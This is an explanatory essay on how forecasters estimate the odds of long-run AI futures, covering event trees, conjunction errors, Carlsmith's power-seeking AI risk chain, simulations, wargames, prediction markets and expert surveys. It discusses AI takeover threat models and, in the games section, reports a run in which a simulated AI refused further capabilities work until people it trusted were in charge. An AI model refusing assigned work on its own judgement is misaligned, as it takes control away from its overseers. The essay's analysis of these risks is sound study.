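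Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group at a forecasting conference in 1982 how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The second group's estimates were about three times as high on average, although an invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break alone. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the break, which the first group had to think of for themselves.

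Scenarios about the end state of society are full of such reasons. Each event in Hammond's timeline, for example, makes the next easier to believe. If a story has ten such events, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Writing out the tree makes the forecaster estimate how likely each detail is, including those a reader of the story might accept without question.

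### Why a long chain can give too low a number

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, which made the total about 2%. Trump won, and Silver later wrote that he had been acting like a pundit. One upset doesn't prove Silver wrong, but a candidate who has survived four stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his chance of surviving the fifth should be higher than 50%.

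Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. A feudalism tree can contain it too. Suppose a forecaster doesn't know whether democratic institutions are weak or strong and thinks each equally likely. If they are weak, each of the four steps has a 90% chance. If they are strong, each has a 10% chance. Taken separately, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying gives 6%. But the steps depend on the same hidden fact, so the correct answer is

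$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9^4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1^4) \approx 33\%$$

A careful forecaster gets 33% from the tree as well. Once the first step happens, institutions are probably weak, so the forecaster assigns 82% to the second step, 89% to the third and 90% to the fourth. People who find it hard to imagine a world where the first three steps have already happened will tend to keep their estimates too close to 50%.

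Reluctance to call anything nearly certain has the same effect. A commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* pointed out that if someone caps the probability of each of ten obvious steps at 99%, the product falls to about 90%, and if they cap each at 95%, it falls to 60%.

Some of Carlsmith's reviewers suspected that this had happened to them. Ben Garfinkel was surprised that his six numbers multiplied to 0.4%, because he would have guessed closer to a couple of percent. Daniel Kokotajlo thought the risk was higher than the product of his numbers. When the superforecasters judged the whole chain at once, they gave it 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. A survey of 42 people in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* found a proportionally smaller gap. The average direct estimate of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 23.2%, while the averages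 for the individual steps multiplied to 18.7%. For the 14 who considered themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%.

The direct estimate is higher than the product in all these cases, but that doesn't show which of the two is wrong. The multiple-stage fallacy would make the product too low, and the conjunction fallacy would make the direct estimate too high. Some of the superforecasters' gap could also come from multiplying medians. If three people give two steps probabilities of 10% and 90%, 90% and 10%, and 10% and 10%, the median for each step is 10% and the product of the medians is 1%, even though two of the three people's own estimates multiply to 9%.

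Carlsmith tried to check for the bias by merging his six steps into three. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This is weak reassurance because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent and was already used to thinking in six steps. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he also replied to critics that leaving a claim whole can hide how many conditions it depends on. One commenter there pointed out that a 5% risk means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, and called that "an awful lot of confidence".

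*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* argues that people overestimate the danger for another reason. If a catastrophe needs every step, a low probability at any step makes the total low. Suppose again that each of four steps is equally likely to have a true chance of 90% or 10%, but this time independently of the others. The average total is 6%, yet the total is below 1% in 11 of the 16 possible combinations. The essay does a similar calculation with the survey's answers and concludes that the true risk is more likely than not under 3%.

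The mathematics is sound, but someone pricing a single bet on the outcome should use the average, because they don't know which combination is real. The result depends on the steps being independent. If all four depend on the strength of institutions, half of the possible worlds have a total of 66%. The essay acknowledges that its conclusion holds only under quite specific assumptions about the structure of the risk.

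### Multiplying the ways things could go well

Soares objected that splitting the danger into required steps makes safety look like the default. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) instead assumes that powerful AI will destroy humanity unless something prevents it, and lists what might. In its four "survival stories", technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research, powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us, or people can reliably detect and disable any system that tries to destroy us. In a commentary, Kate Vredenburgh describes this approach as reversing the usual reasoning.

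The probability of destruction is then the chance that the first story fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each story has, say, a 30% chance of success when the earlier ones fail, the chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or 24%. To bring that down to Carlsmith's 5% with equal chances, each story would need about a 53% chance of success. Someone who thinks 5% is too high therefore has to give at least one story a better than even chance of success if the earlier ones fail.

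The arithmetic is the same as before, but any future that isn't on the path in Carlsmith's tree counts as safe, while any future that isn't on the list of survival stories counts as a disaster.

Leonard Dung, also replying to Cappelen and colleagues, thinks they gave too little attention to a world with many superhuman AI systems. People might not be able to control these systems or give them good goals, but any system that tried to take over would have to get past the others, which is similar to why no human dictator has conquered the world. Cappelen and colleagues count such worlds under detecting and disabling dangerous systems, but Dung replies that a future affects the estimate only if the forecaster thinks about it. Adding an entry for "any other way we survive" doesn't help much, since nobody can judge the probability of futures they haven't imagined.

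Mostaque's claim is open to the same objection, because his list contains only one good future. Suppose symbiosis has a 10% chance. If nothing else can last, feudalism and fragmentation get the other 90%. Now add human retirement and an economy much like today's, and give each a 30% chance if the ones before it fail. The share left for feudalism and fragmentation falls to 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 44%, with no change in the odds of symbiosis. (This still counts every other unlisted future as bad.)

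Dung recommends using both methods. Either list can be incomplete, so listing routes to disaster gives a lower bound on the probability of disaster, and listing survival stories gives an upper bound. Comparing the two is a useful test, because if the lower bound comes out above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. But the bounds hold only if the probabilities of the individual steps are right. Someone too confident that governments will fail, for example, can set the lower bound too high.

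### Allowing for a faulty argument

A tree can have sensible numbers at every step and still be the wrong tree. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is really the probability of the event if the argument behind it is sound. With *X* for the event and *A* for "the argument is sound", the full probability is

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

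"Probing the Improbable" deals with tiny risks, such as the chance that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is, the total probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

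A flaw rate of one in a thousand is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers don't need to be retracted. Even hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, give the wrong dose about 1–2% of the time.

When the estimate is moderate and the argument is very reliable, the correction hardly matters; it might turn 10% into 10.001%. But nobody should be 99.9% sure of an argument about who will own the economy in fifty years. Ord and colleagues suggest judging separately whether the theory is adequate, whether the model built from it is adequate, and whether the calculation is correct. For the feudalism tree, the theory might be that whoever owns the machines holds power, and the model is the four steps. If the theory has an 80%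 chance of being adequate, the model has a 70% chance given an adequate theory, and the multiplication is 100% certain to be correct, then the argument has a 56% chance of being sound.

If lasting feudalism has a 20% chance when the argument is flawed, the tree's 6% becomes

$$0.06 \times 0.56 + 0.20 \times 0.44 \approx 12\%$$

Most of that 12% comes from the 20%, which nothing in the tree justifies. Changing the 20% to 5% lowers the answer to just under 6%, and changing it to 50% raises the answer to about 25%.

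The correction lowers high estimates in the same way. Suppose an argument puts the chance of feudalism or fragmentation at 85%. If the argument has the same 56% chance of being sound, and the chance of either outcome is 40% if it isn't, the overall estimate should be about 65%. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion would justify a higher estimate, because if each has a 44% chance of being flawed, both are flawed only 19% of the time. But many arguments for feudalism assume that people lose their power when they lose their jobs, and if that assumption is wrong, all of those arguments are flawed.

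## Simulating many futures and counting how they end

A literal count of a hundred timelines would come from a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer runs the modeller's rules many times from a range of starting conditions, using random numbers wherever chance plays a part. Unlike in an event tree, where the order of the steps is fixed in advance, events in a simulation can happen in any order, more than once, or not at all.

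### A model small enough to check by hand

Suppose, for illustration, that society starts out open, meaning that all three futures are still possible. Each year it has a 4% chance of becoming feudal, a 3% chance of fragmenting and a 1% chance of reaching symbiosis. Otherwise it stays open. The three futures are absorbing states, so a run of the model that enters one never leaves it.

To find the share of runs that end in feudalism, add the chance that it arrives in the first year, the chance that it arrives in the second, and so on:

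$$0.04 + 0.92 \times 0.04 + 0.92^2 \times 0.04 + \dots = \frac{0.04}{1 - 0.92} = 50\%$$

The same calculation gives 37.5% for fragmentation and 12.5% for symbiosis. Typically, 87 or 88 out of a hundred timelines would end in feudalism or fragmentation, and a writer could fairly call that the vast majority.

These shares depend only on the ratios between the three rates. If every rate were a tenth as large, the shares would stay the same, but the average wait for an ending would grow from 12.5 years to 125. Someone who knows only the shares therefore can't tell whether society has a few years or a century left to choose.

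If the yearly chance of symbiosis rises from 1% to 3%, feudalism falls to 40%, fragmentation falls to 30%, and symbiosis rises to 30%. It would be very hard to learn from experience which rate is right. Someone who watched a single open society for ten years would have about a 7% chance of seeing symbiosis at the lower rate and a 20% chance at the higher one, so they would probably see none either way.

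A modeller who can't decide between the rates can treat them as different starting conditions. If half of the runs start with strong institutions and the 3% rate, and half start with weak institutions and the 1% rate, the estimated probability of symbiosis is the average of 30% and 12.5%, or about 21%. The modeller still has to choose what share of the runs start with strong institutions.

The results change much more if the futures can lapse. Suppose feudalism has a 2% chance each year of breaking down and returning society to the open state. Every run that enters feudalism then eventually leaves it, so the only permanent endings are fragmentation and symbiosis. If all three can lapse, no run ever ends, so we can only count how many runs are in each state at some late date.

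| Rules | Feudalism | Fragmentation | Symbiosis | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rates, nothing lapses | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Symbiosis rate raised to 3% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Original rates, feudalism lapses at 2% a year | 0% | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Original rates, all three lapse at 2% a year | 40% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| The same, but symbiosis lapses at only 0.2% a year | 21.1% | 15.8% | 52.6% | 10.5% |

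In the last row, society is still four times as likely to become feudal as symbiotic in any open year. But symbiosis accounts for more than half of the runs, because it lasts ten times as long once it begins. Someone who thinks good futures are rare but durable could therefore accept all the original rates but still reject Mostaque's conclusion.

### Basins and cliffs

Mostaque calls his three futures attractors, and a model can give that word an exact meaning. Let *x* be the share of the world's AI computing that the five largest companies run, and suppose, again for illustration, that it changes at a rate proportional to

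$$x(1-x)(x-0.3)$$

If the share starts above 30%, this is positive and the share rises towards 100%, while a share that starts below 30% falls towards zero. The model therefore has two attractors, 0% and 100%, and 30% is the boundary between their basins.

The basin of complete concentration covers 70% of the possible starting points, but we can treat that figure as the probability of concentration only if society is equally likely to start at any of them. If we knew that the real share was 35%, concentration would be certain in this model. If we knew only that the share was between 25% and 35%, with every value equally likely, the chance would be 50%. A court could also push the share back across the boundary by breaking up the largest company.

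In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of *The Last Economy*, Ugo Bardi objects that Mostaque has no model behind terms like "attractor" and "basin of attraction", which Bardi calls wallpaper. Bardi, who writes about how complex systems collapse, finds no equations in the book and no "stocks and flows", the quantities that build up in a system and the rates at which they change. He does think Mostaque is sharp on how network effects lead to monopoly.

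Bardi also argues that predicting three stable futures means assuming society will settle into one of them without crashing. He writes that complex systems under stress tend to overshoot and then decline faster than they grew. He calls this the Seneca effect, after the Roman philosopher who observed that fortunes grow slowly and collapse quickly. He expects AI to run into limits on energy, copper, lithium and cooling water, and says the book ignores these limits.

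Bardi's first objection is hard to answer, since nobody can measure a basin without a model. His second objection also depends on a model, which the review doesn't provide. Only about 5% of the crises in CrisisDB ended in some kind of collapse, so collapse is not the usual result of stress, though none of those societies had to meet the energy demands of data centres. A system can also overshoot an attractor and still settle there, as a pendulum swings past its resting point many times before it stops.

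Leaving out collapse could still distort the probabilities. If the small model had collapse as a fourth absorbing state, with a 2% chance each year, 20% of the runs would end in collapse. The combined share for feudalism and fragmentation would fall from 87.5% to 70%, and the share for symbiosis would fall from 12.5% to 10%.

### Where the numbers in a billion runs come from

*AI Futures* (2024), a self-published online book, comes closer to a literal count than Mostaque does. It claims to map society's path from 2025 to 2050 with 1.3 billion Monte Carlo simulations. Its opening page has unfilled placeholders for the authors' names and institution. The link to the code is also a placeholder, so nobody can rerun the model from the book alone.

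The book builds 64 scenarios from every combination of answers to six yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI development will be centralised and whether democracy will survive. It then groups the scenarios into three futures. It gives a 42% chance to "Adaptive Integration", in which people work alongside AI and democracy survives. It gives 31% to "Fragmented Disruption", which brings mass unemployment and authoritarian rule, and 27% to "Constrained Evolution", in which people deliberately slow AI down.

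The numbers start with 120 sources, which the researchers scored for quality and relevance. Every question begins at 50%. Each source then changes the logarithm of the odds by

$$(\text{quality} - 0.5) \times \text{relevance}$$

upwards if it supports one answer and downwards if it supports the other. A source with a quality of 0.8 and a relevance of 1 moves the probability from 50% to about 57%. Ten such sources on the same side move it to 95%, even if all ten repeat a single forecast.

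The book calls this Bayesian inference, but Bayes's rule depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the answer is yes than if it is no, which a quality score doesn't measure. An excellent study of falling computer chip prices might be almost equally likely whether or not AI development is centralised, in which case it should hardly change the odds. With this formula, the probabilities depend heavily on how many articles the researchers collected on each side.

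The researchers also set the strengths of 22 causal links between the answers. Centralisation, for example, raises the chance of authoritarian rule with a strength of 0.25, and unemployment raises it with a strength of 0.18. The researchers give a one-line reason for each link but don't derive its strength from data. They tested the effect of halving all the strengths, raising them by half and doubling them. These tests help show how much the results depend on the strengths, but they all use the same 22 links, so they can't show the effect of adding a missing one.

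Running such a model more often reduces only the sampling error, which is the error from looking at a limited number of random runs. For a share *p* and *n* independent runs, the 95% margin is about

$$\pm\, 2\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In the small model, where 87.5% of runs end in feudalism or fragmentation, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points with a hundred runs. With 1.3 billion runs, it would shrink to about 0.002 points. But changing the yearly chance of symbiosis from 1% to 3% moves that share by 17.5 points, however many runs there are. In *AI Futures*, the results had already settled after about 3,000 iterations.

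Even the figure of 1.3 billion is doubtful. The book says it is the product of 64 scenarios, 26 years, 5,000 iterations and four versions of the model, but those numbers multiply to about 33 million. Multiplying 64 scenarios, 26 years, 160 parameters and 5,000 iterations does give about 1.3 billion. If that is how the researchers got the figure, they counted every parameter in every year as a separate future.

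The three headline percentages also appear not to have come from a count. The book divides 266,240 "temporal combinations" among the futures, with 111,821 for Adaptive Integration, 82,534 for Fragmented Disruption and 71,885 for Constrained Evolution. Taking 42%, 31% and 27% of the total and rounding to the nearest whole number gives exactly these counts. A real tally would almost never fall so close to whole percentages, so the counts were probably calculated from the percentages.

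The book's list of scenarios, *Appendix B*, also contradicts the percentages. Constrained Evolution can't have a 27% chance, because it requires AI progress to hit barriers, which the book gives only an 8.9% chance. The two futures in which democracy survives have a combined chance of 69%, but the book gives democracy only a 36.1% chance of surviving.

The most likely single scenario, at 11.6%, has a code that stands for rapid progress, no AGI, mass unemployment, safe AI, centralised development and authoritarian rule. *Appendix B* nevertheless describes it as a world where "democratic institutions adapt" and counts it towards Adaptive Integration. Anyone with a pocket calculator can check which is right by multiplying the book's probabilities for the six answers in the code:

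$$0.911 \times 0.557 \times 0.749 \times 0.597 \times 0.779 \times 0.639 \approx 11.3\%$$

That is almost the reported figure, whereas replacing authoritarian rule with democracy gives 6.4%. The code is therefore probably right and the description wrong. The second most likely scenario, at 9.2%, has the same problem. Moving both scenarios to Fragmented Disruption, where their codes belong, would raise its probability from 31% to 52% and cut that of Adaptive Integration from 42% to 21%, making the bad future the most likely one without any new runs.

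The simulation's causal links and random draws only changed the probability of the top scenario from 11.3% to 11.6%. Nearly all of that probability came from the six percentages that the researchers got by scoring articles.

### A simulation that can be checked against history

A far more convincing simulation used only 30 runs. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2020) examines why China repeatedly united under one government while Europe stayed divided into many states. One popular explanation is that mountains and seas break Europe up, but critics point out that China is more mountainous. The researchers built a model to test whether geography could produce the difference.

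The model divides the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of 28 kilometres, about a day's walk. It starts in 1000 BCE with every hexagon as an independent state and runs in five-year steps until 1500 CE. Fertile hexagons get into more wars because their land is more valuable, and the winner of a war annexes the losing hexagon. Hexagons on a state's border can also secede, especially in rough terrain.

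The chance that state *i* beats state *j* is

$$\frac{Y_i}{(Y_i + Y_j)(1 + g)}$$

where *Y* is the total farm output of each state and *g* measures how hard the terrain and climate make conquest. On easy ground *g* is zero, so two equal states each win half the time. In very rugged country *g* is 2, so each wins one time in six and the remaining two thirds of wars change nothing. A state that wins gains land and becomes more likely to win again, much like the feedback loop that Mostaque describes for technology companies.

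Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues measured unity with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the states' shares of the land. One state that owns all the land scores 1, and five equal states score 0.2. China's average score passed 0.5 after about 300 steps, or around 500 CE, and came close to 1 by 1500. Europe's was still about 0.2 at the end.

China first united in 221 BCE, well before it does in the model. The researchers reply that much of the south remained outside the first emperors' control, and that Yunnan, the last of the southern provinces, joined only in 1276. The model also fails to produce anything like the Mongol Empire. Readers can identify these successes and failures because they know what happened, so they can't check a simulation of 2050 in the same way.

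Changing one assumption at a time shows what the result depends on. When the researchers removed every obstacle to conquest, Europe also united, but a few centuries after China. When they restored the obstacles but made all land equally fertile, China still united first. The difference disappeared only when they made both changes together. The same rules can therefore lead to one large state or many smaller ones, depending on the starting map.

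The rules could be wrong even though the model matches history well, because the researchers knew the histories of China and Europe before they built it and chose some of its seven parameters by judgement. For example, they set the rate of secession low so that secession wouldn't be the main cause of Europe's division. But they took several other values from statistics on past battles, and China still united first when they changed the data on farmland or the rule for starting wars. The model therefore has much better support than a list of causal strengths with no data behind them.

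We can't use the model to predict whether AI will concentrate power, because its rules are about farmland and marching armies. A similar model of AI would need its own measured rules, such as how often the leading company loses its lead and how often governments break up monopolies. Researchers could test some of these rules on the history of railways, oil or telephones. They couldn't test the rule for what governments do when they no longer need workers, because there is no history of governments in that position.

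### Games in which people make the decisions

In strategy games, people make the decisions, so no one has to write equations for human behaviour. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the United States, China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu as they race to build advanced AI. The facilitators ran 43 games over four years, with almost 200 hours of play. Players often negotiated international agreements and then struggled to keep them in force.

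Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) came up with the idea for the game *Intelligence Rising* after taking part in a three-person role play in 2017 that "did not end well". CSER's page on the game lists its aims, which are to make transformative AI and its dangers feel more plausible to officials, company staff and students, to teach them about AI governance, and to study how they think. Estimating the odds of each ending isn't among these aims, and a game that makes dangers vivid may not be a neutral way to estimate how likely they are.

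Forty-three games would also be a small sample. If 30 of them ended badly (an invented figure), the rate of bad endings would be 70%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That margin is calculated as if the games were independent, but they share rules and facilitators, so a mistake in the rules could affect all 43.

The similarly named AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that published the scenario *AI 2027*, has run its own exercise more than 30 times. According to its *About Us* page, 8 to 14 people play for four hours, and past players include AI researchers, congressional staffers and journalists. Most games end with superintelligence being developed. The AI follows human intentions in some games but not in others. Cyberattacks happen in every game, Taiwan is invaded in some, and a few have escalated to a world war. The page gives no counts for any of these outcomes.

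Every game starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The organisers chose that date because they think events are much harder to predict after it. The games therefore provide no evidence about futures in which AI progress stalls first or China never gets the copy. The organisers also used earlier games to help write *AI 2027*, so later games that end the way the scenario does are not independent support for it.

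Dice also affect how the game ends. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI. The AI player starts by rolling dice to draw the AI's goals from a distribution that includes harmless goals, dangerous goals and mixtures. If the designers gave dangerous goals a 60% chance, for example, the AI would start out dangerous in about 60% of games, however well the humans played. A count of the endings would then partly reflect the designers' estimate of how often AI goes wrong.

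The rest depends on the players. Adler says that a real superintelligence would have better plans than he did, so the games could understate what such an AI might achieve. The human players may also make poor choices. A player in one game said that China was unusually worried about AI but had little leverage to push for a pause, because it had nothing to offer an unwilling United States. An organiser thought China could have been more aggressive. Each half-hour round stands for a few months, so players have minutes for negotiations that might take a government weeks.

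That player had also tried a version in which the American government, rather than the Chinese, was worried and competent. The United States led an international pause and the humans won easily, whereas the AIs won easily in the Chinese version. These are only two games, but they suggest that the instructions for a single role can matter more than anything the players do. A designer could probably get almost any share of good endings by choosing how often the American president is cautious.

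Other exercises leave even less to chance. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the "Day After AGI" exercises at the research organisation RAND. Participants receive a crisis at the start, and someone acting as the National Security Advisor leads them in discussing how the United States should respond. The designers choose the future in advance, so repeating the exercise can't show how likely that future is.

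Games are better at revealing moves that nobody had written into a model. In one run of the AI Futures exercise, the American AI refused to do further capabilities work until people it trusted were in charge. Someone building an event tree could add that possibility but would still have to estimate its probability.

Organisers could also use games to compare policies. They might assign players at random to the two versions above and run each version 20 times. If 15 of the 20 games with a cautious American government ended in a pause, but only 5 of the 20 with a cautious Chinese one did, the difference would probably not be due to luck. The result would describe how people play under each set of instructions. To get real-world odds, someone would still have to estimate how likely each kind of government is and how closely real leaders would behave like the players.

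## Asking experts, crowds and markets

Event trees and simulations depend on guessed inputs, so it may be simpler to ask people directly what they expect. Researchers survey experts, and forecasting sites combine the answers of volunteers. Prediction markets let people trade tickets that pay out if an event happens, and the ticket price serves as the probability.

People can draw on knowledge that no modeller has written down. But a badly worded question can spoil their answers, and nobody can check for decades whether a forecast about the end state of society was right.

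### Five worlds and three sets of odds

*Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak (2023), describes five possible futures. In AI-Fizzle, AI stalls and disappoints people, as nuclear power did. In Futurama, AI changes life as much as the industrial revolution did, mostly for the better, and people still use it as a tool. In AI-Dystopia, much the same technology brings mass surveillance and job losses and makes a tiny elite rich. People also lose an old defence against oppression, because machines carry out orders that humans might refuse.

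In the other two worlds, AIs improve themselves until they are like a new species. In Singularia they act like benevolent gods toward people, and in Paperclipalypse they wipe people out.

Aaronson and Barak didn't give odds. They borrowed the format from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds that correspond to possible answers to an unsolved problem in computer science. Impagliazzo's worlds exclude one another, but society could end up in a mixture of Aaronson and Barak's worlds, move between them or reach a future they didn't list. Aaronson and Barak also note that people might disagree about whether a given future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia. When the physicist John Preskill asked in the comments where cyborgs belonged, Aaronson replied that it depended on whether you consider life as a cyborg to be "heaven, hell, or neither".

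Other people soon put odds on Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds. In Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), volunteers divide 100% among the five. *Which AI future will we get?* (69 traders) and *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* (77 traders) use the same list on Manifold, where people bet with a play currency called mana.

| World | Metaculus, 230 forecasters | Manifold, 69 traders | Manifold, 77 traders |
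|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 6% | 10% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 19% | 38% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 30% | 7% |

With 245 forecasters, Metaculus had Futurama at 30.6%, AI-Dystopia at 24.4% and Singularia at 19%, which leaves about 26% for AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse together. With 195 forecasters, it apparently had those two at 29.5% and 7.7%, or about 37% together. The newcomers alone could hardly have caused that much change, but the site gives recent forecasts more weight, so a fairly small group of active users can move the combined forecast.

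Of the five worlds, AI-Dystopia, with its tiny elite, is the closest to Mostaque's digital feudalism. None matches his great fragmentation. The forecasts still limit the combined probability of his two futures, because neither a world run by benevolent AIs nor a world without people is feudal or fragmented in his sense. The 230 Metaculus forecasters gave those two worlds a combined 36.5%, which leaves at most about 63% for feudalism and fragmentation. The maximum is 51% in the 69-trader market and 55% in the 77-trader one.

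If they took Aaronson and Barak's definitions seriously, all three crowds therefore reject "the vast majority", mainly because they think machines may end up in charge. We can also infer little from their odds about how power would be shared if people stayed in control.

### Betting on the year 2150

The two Manifold markets use the same one-line descriptions of the five worlds, but the probability of extinction is 30% in one and 7% in the other. How they will settle may explain part of the difference. Metaculus has scheduled its question to resolve on 1 January 2050, but both Manifold markets run until 2150.

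The creator of the 69-trader market plans to use the market's prices as a guide when resolving it, and to overrule them if they seem mistaken or manipulated. If no world fits, the creator will choose the closest or split the payout. According to its description, the market is "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market". The rule for the 77-trader market is "Resolves based on the opinions of Manifold moderators in 2150."

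Prices in the 69-trader Manifold market have swung widely. Extinction was at 22% with 44 traders, 16% with 51, 9% with 55 and 30% with 69. AI-Fizzle moved even more in relative terms, falling from 20% with 51 traders to 0.7% with 55. It's hard to think of any AI news that would justify a change that large.

The Manifold market with 77 traders looks steadier, at least recently. When it had 73 traders, extinction was also at 7%, while Singularia was at 43%. But one person had bought 2,000 mana of a single answer, about a fifth of the 9,931 mana traded in the market up to then.

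In an ordinary market, a gap between 30% and 7% would attract traders looking for an easy profit. A trader could pay 70 for a ticket against extinction in one market and 7 for a ticket on extinction in the other. If both markets settle the same way, one ticket pays 100 whatever happens, for a profit of 23 on an outlay of 77. But the profit takes 124 years to arrive, a return of about 0.2% a year. One trader noticed the duplicate market and mentioned it "if anyone cares about arbitrage in 120 years".

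Traders who are right also earn little. Someone who is certain that the chance of extinction is 30%, and who buys at a market price of 7%, can expect a return of about 1.2% a year. They could never spend it, because the contract pays out only if everyone is dead. So people who fear extinction have little reason to push the price up.

Traders can still profit sooner by selling to each other. When someone asked why anyone would bet "yes", another trader answered that you might believe "the perceived probability will increase in the future". A price set this way reflects what traders expect other traders to think.

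Another trader joked that after an AI dystopia the market "will be forced to resolve as singularia". This is a real problem for any question about who holds power, because if a few companies or one government control everything in 2150, they may also control whoever decides the bet.

### A share of the vote, published as a probability

Experts who answer a survey don't have to wait for a payout, but a researcher who wants to reward accuracy still needs a way to judge their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, tried using its own panel to judge them.

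*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from LEAP, a panel of more than 300 experts (computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers), 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The disagreement among experts was about as large as each expert's own uncertainty.

One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do roughly half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person about eight hours, and it can plan and book a family holiday, but it rarely solves difficult scientific problems. In the rapid scenario, it writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer.

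The institute asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow, which leaves about half for moderate. When the institute announced the results in November 2025, it wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario, but the question hadn't asked how likely each scenario was.

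Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), an Effective Altruism Forum post that began as a complaint about something else, led to the discovery of the error. Bouchard pointed out that an election model's prediction that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning the election.

To see how far apart the two numbers can be, let *r* be the probability that progress really is rapid. Let *a* be the share of panellists who will choose "rapid" if it is, and *b* the share who will choose it if it isn't. The share to expect is

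$$r\,a + (1-r)\,b$$

Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 16% chance, that 90% of the panel will recognise it if it comes, and that 10% will choose it even if it doesn't. That expert would expect about 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress (0.16 × 0.9 + 0.84 × 0.1). Another expert might think rapid progress has a 46% chance, but that only half of the panel will recognise it and nobody will choose it otherwise. This expert would also answer 23%, despite thinking rapid progress is nearly three times as likely as the first expert does.

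The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scored the squared error, which rewards giving the average, so the expert with a 16% chance should say 23%. If it had scored the plain distance between the answer and the result, that expert should have said 10%, the share in the outcome they think most likely. Few people would work this out halfway through a long survey, and at least one respondent later said he had given his own probability instead.

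In a reply to Bouchard, one of the report's authors argued that people will probably still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was slow or rapid, and that a panel vote can settle the question when no fact will. The vote also lets the institute reward good forecasts, which it couldn't do if it only asked people what they believed. The author thought it reasonable to present the results as probabilities, but agreed that the report needed to explain this choice and to say that each probability was only the chance of a scenario being the best match of the three.

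Bouchard tested this defence by imagining a question about what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that Eyjafjallajökull, in Iceland, has erupted again. The share will be close to 0% or 100%, so somebody who thinks an eruption has a 49% chance might sensibly answer 0%. But if answers are scored by squared error, the best answer is 49%. The institute's method therefore recovers a probability when it is clear whether the event happened and everyone understands the scoring. Neither condition is safe to assume for "rapid progress", and the institute chose a vote because it expected people to disagree.

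By 2 December the institute had changed its report, keeping the 23% figure but giving it a different meaning. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

Bouchard originally complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. If the lowest option on the list is already ambitious, people may take it as a baseline and raise all their expectations. The report's author replied that "best match" covers slower futures too, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. For software, at least, the scenario no longer looks ambitious. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gives even odds that by 2030 an AI will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster gives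 the same odds for 2028. The slow scenario requires success at only about half of such tasks. But to find out whether the original list had influenced panellists, the institute would have had to give some of them a list with a slower option.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer question about artificial general intelligence avoids the mistake. The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. This will either happen or not, so the median expert's answer of 80% is a real probability, though strictly it is the probability that most of the panel will agree, not that the system will exist.

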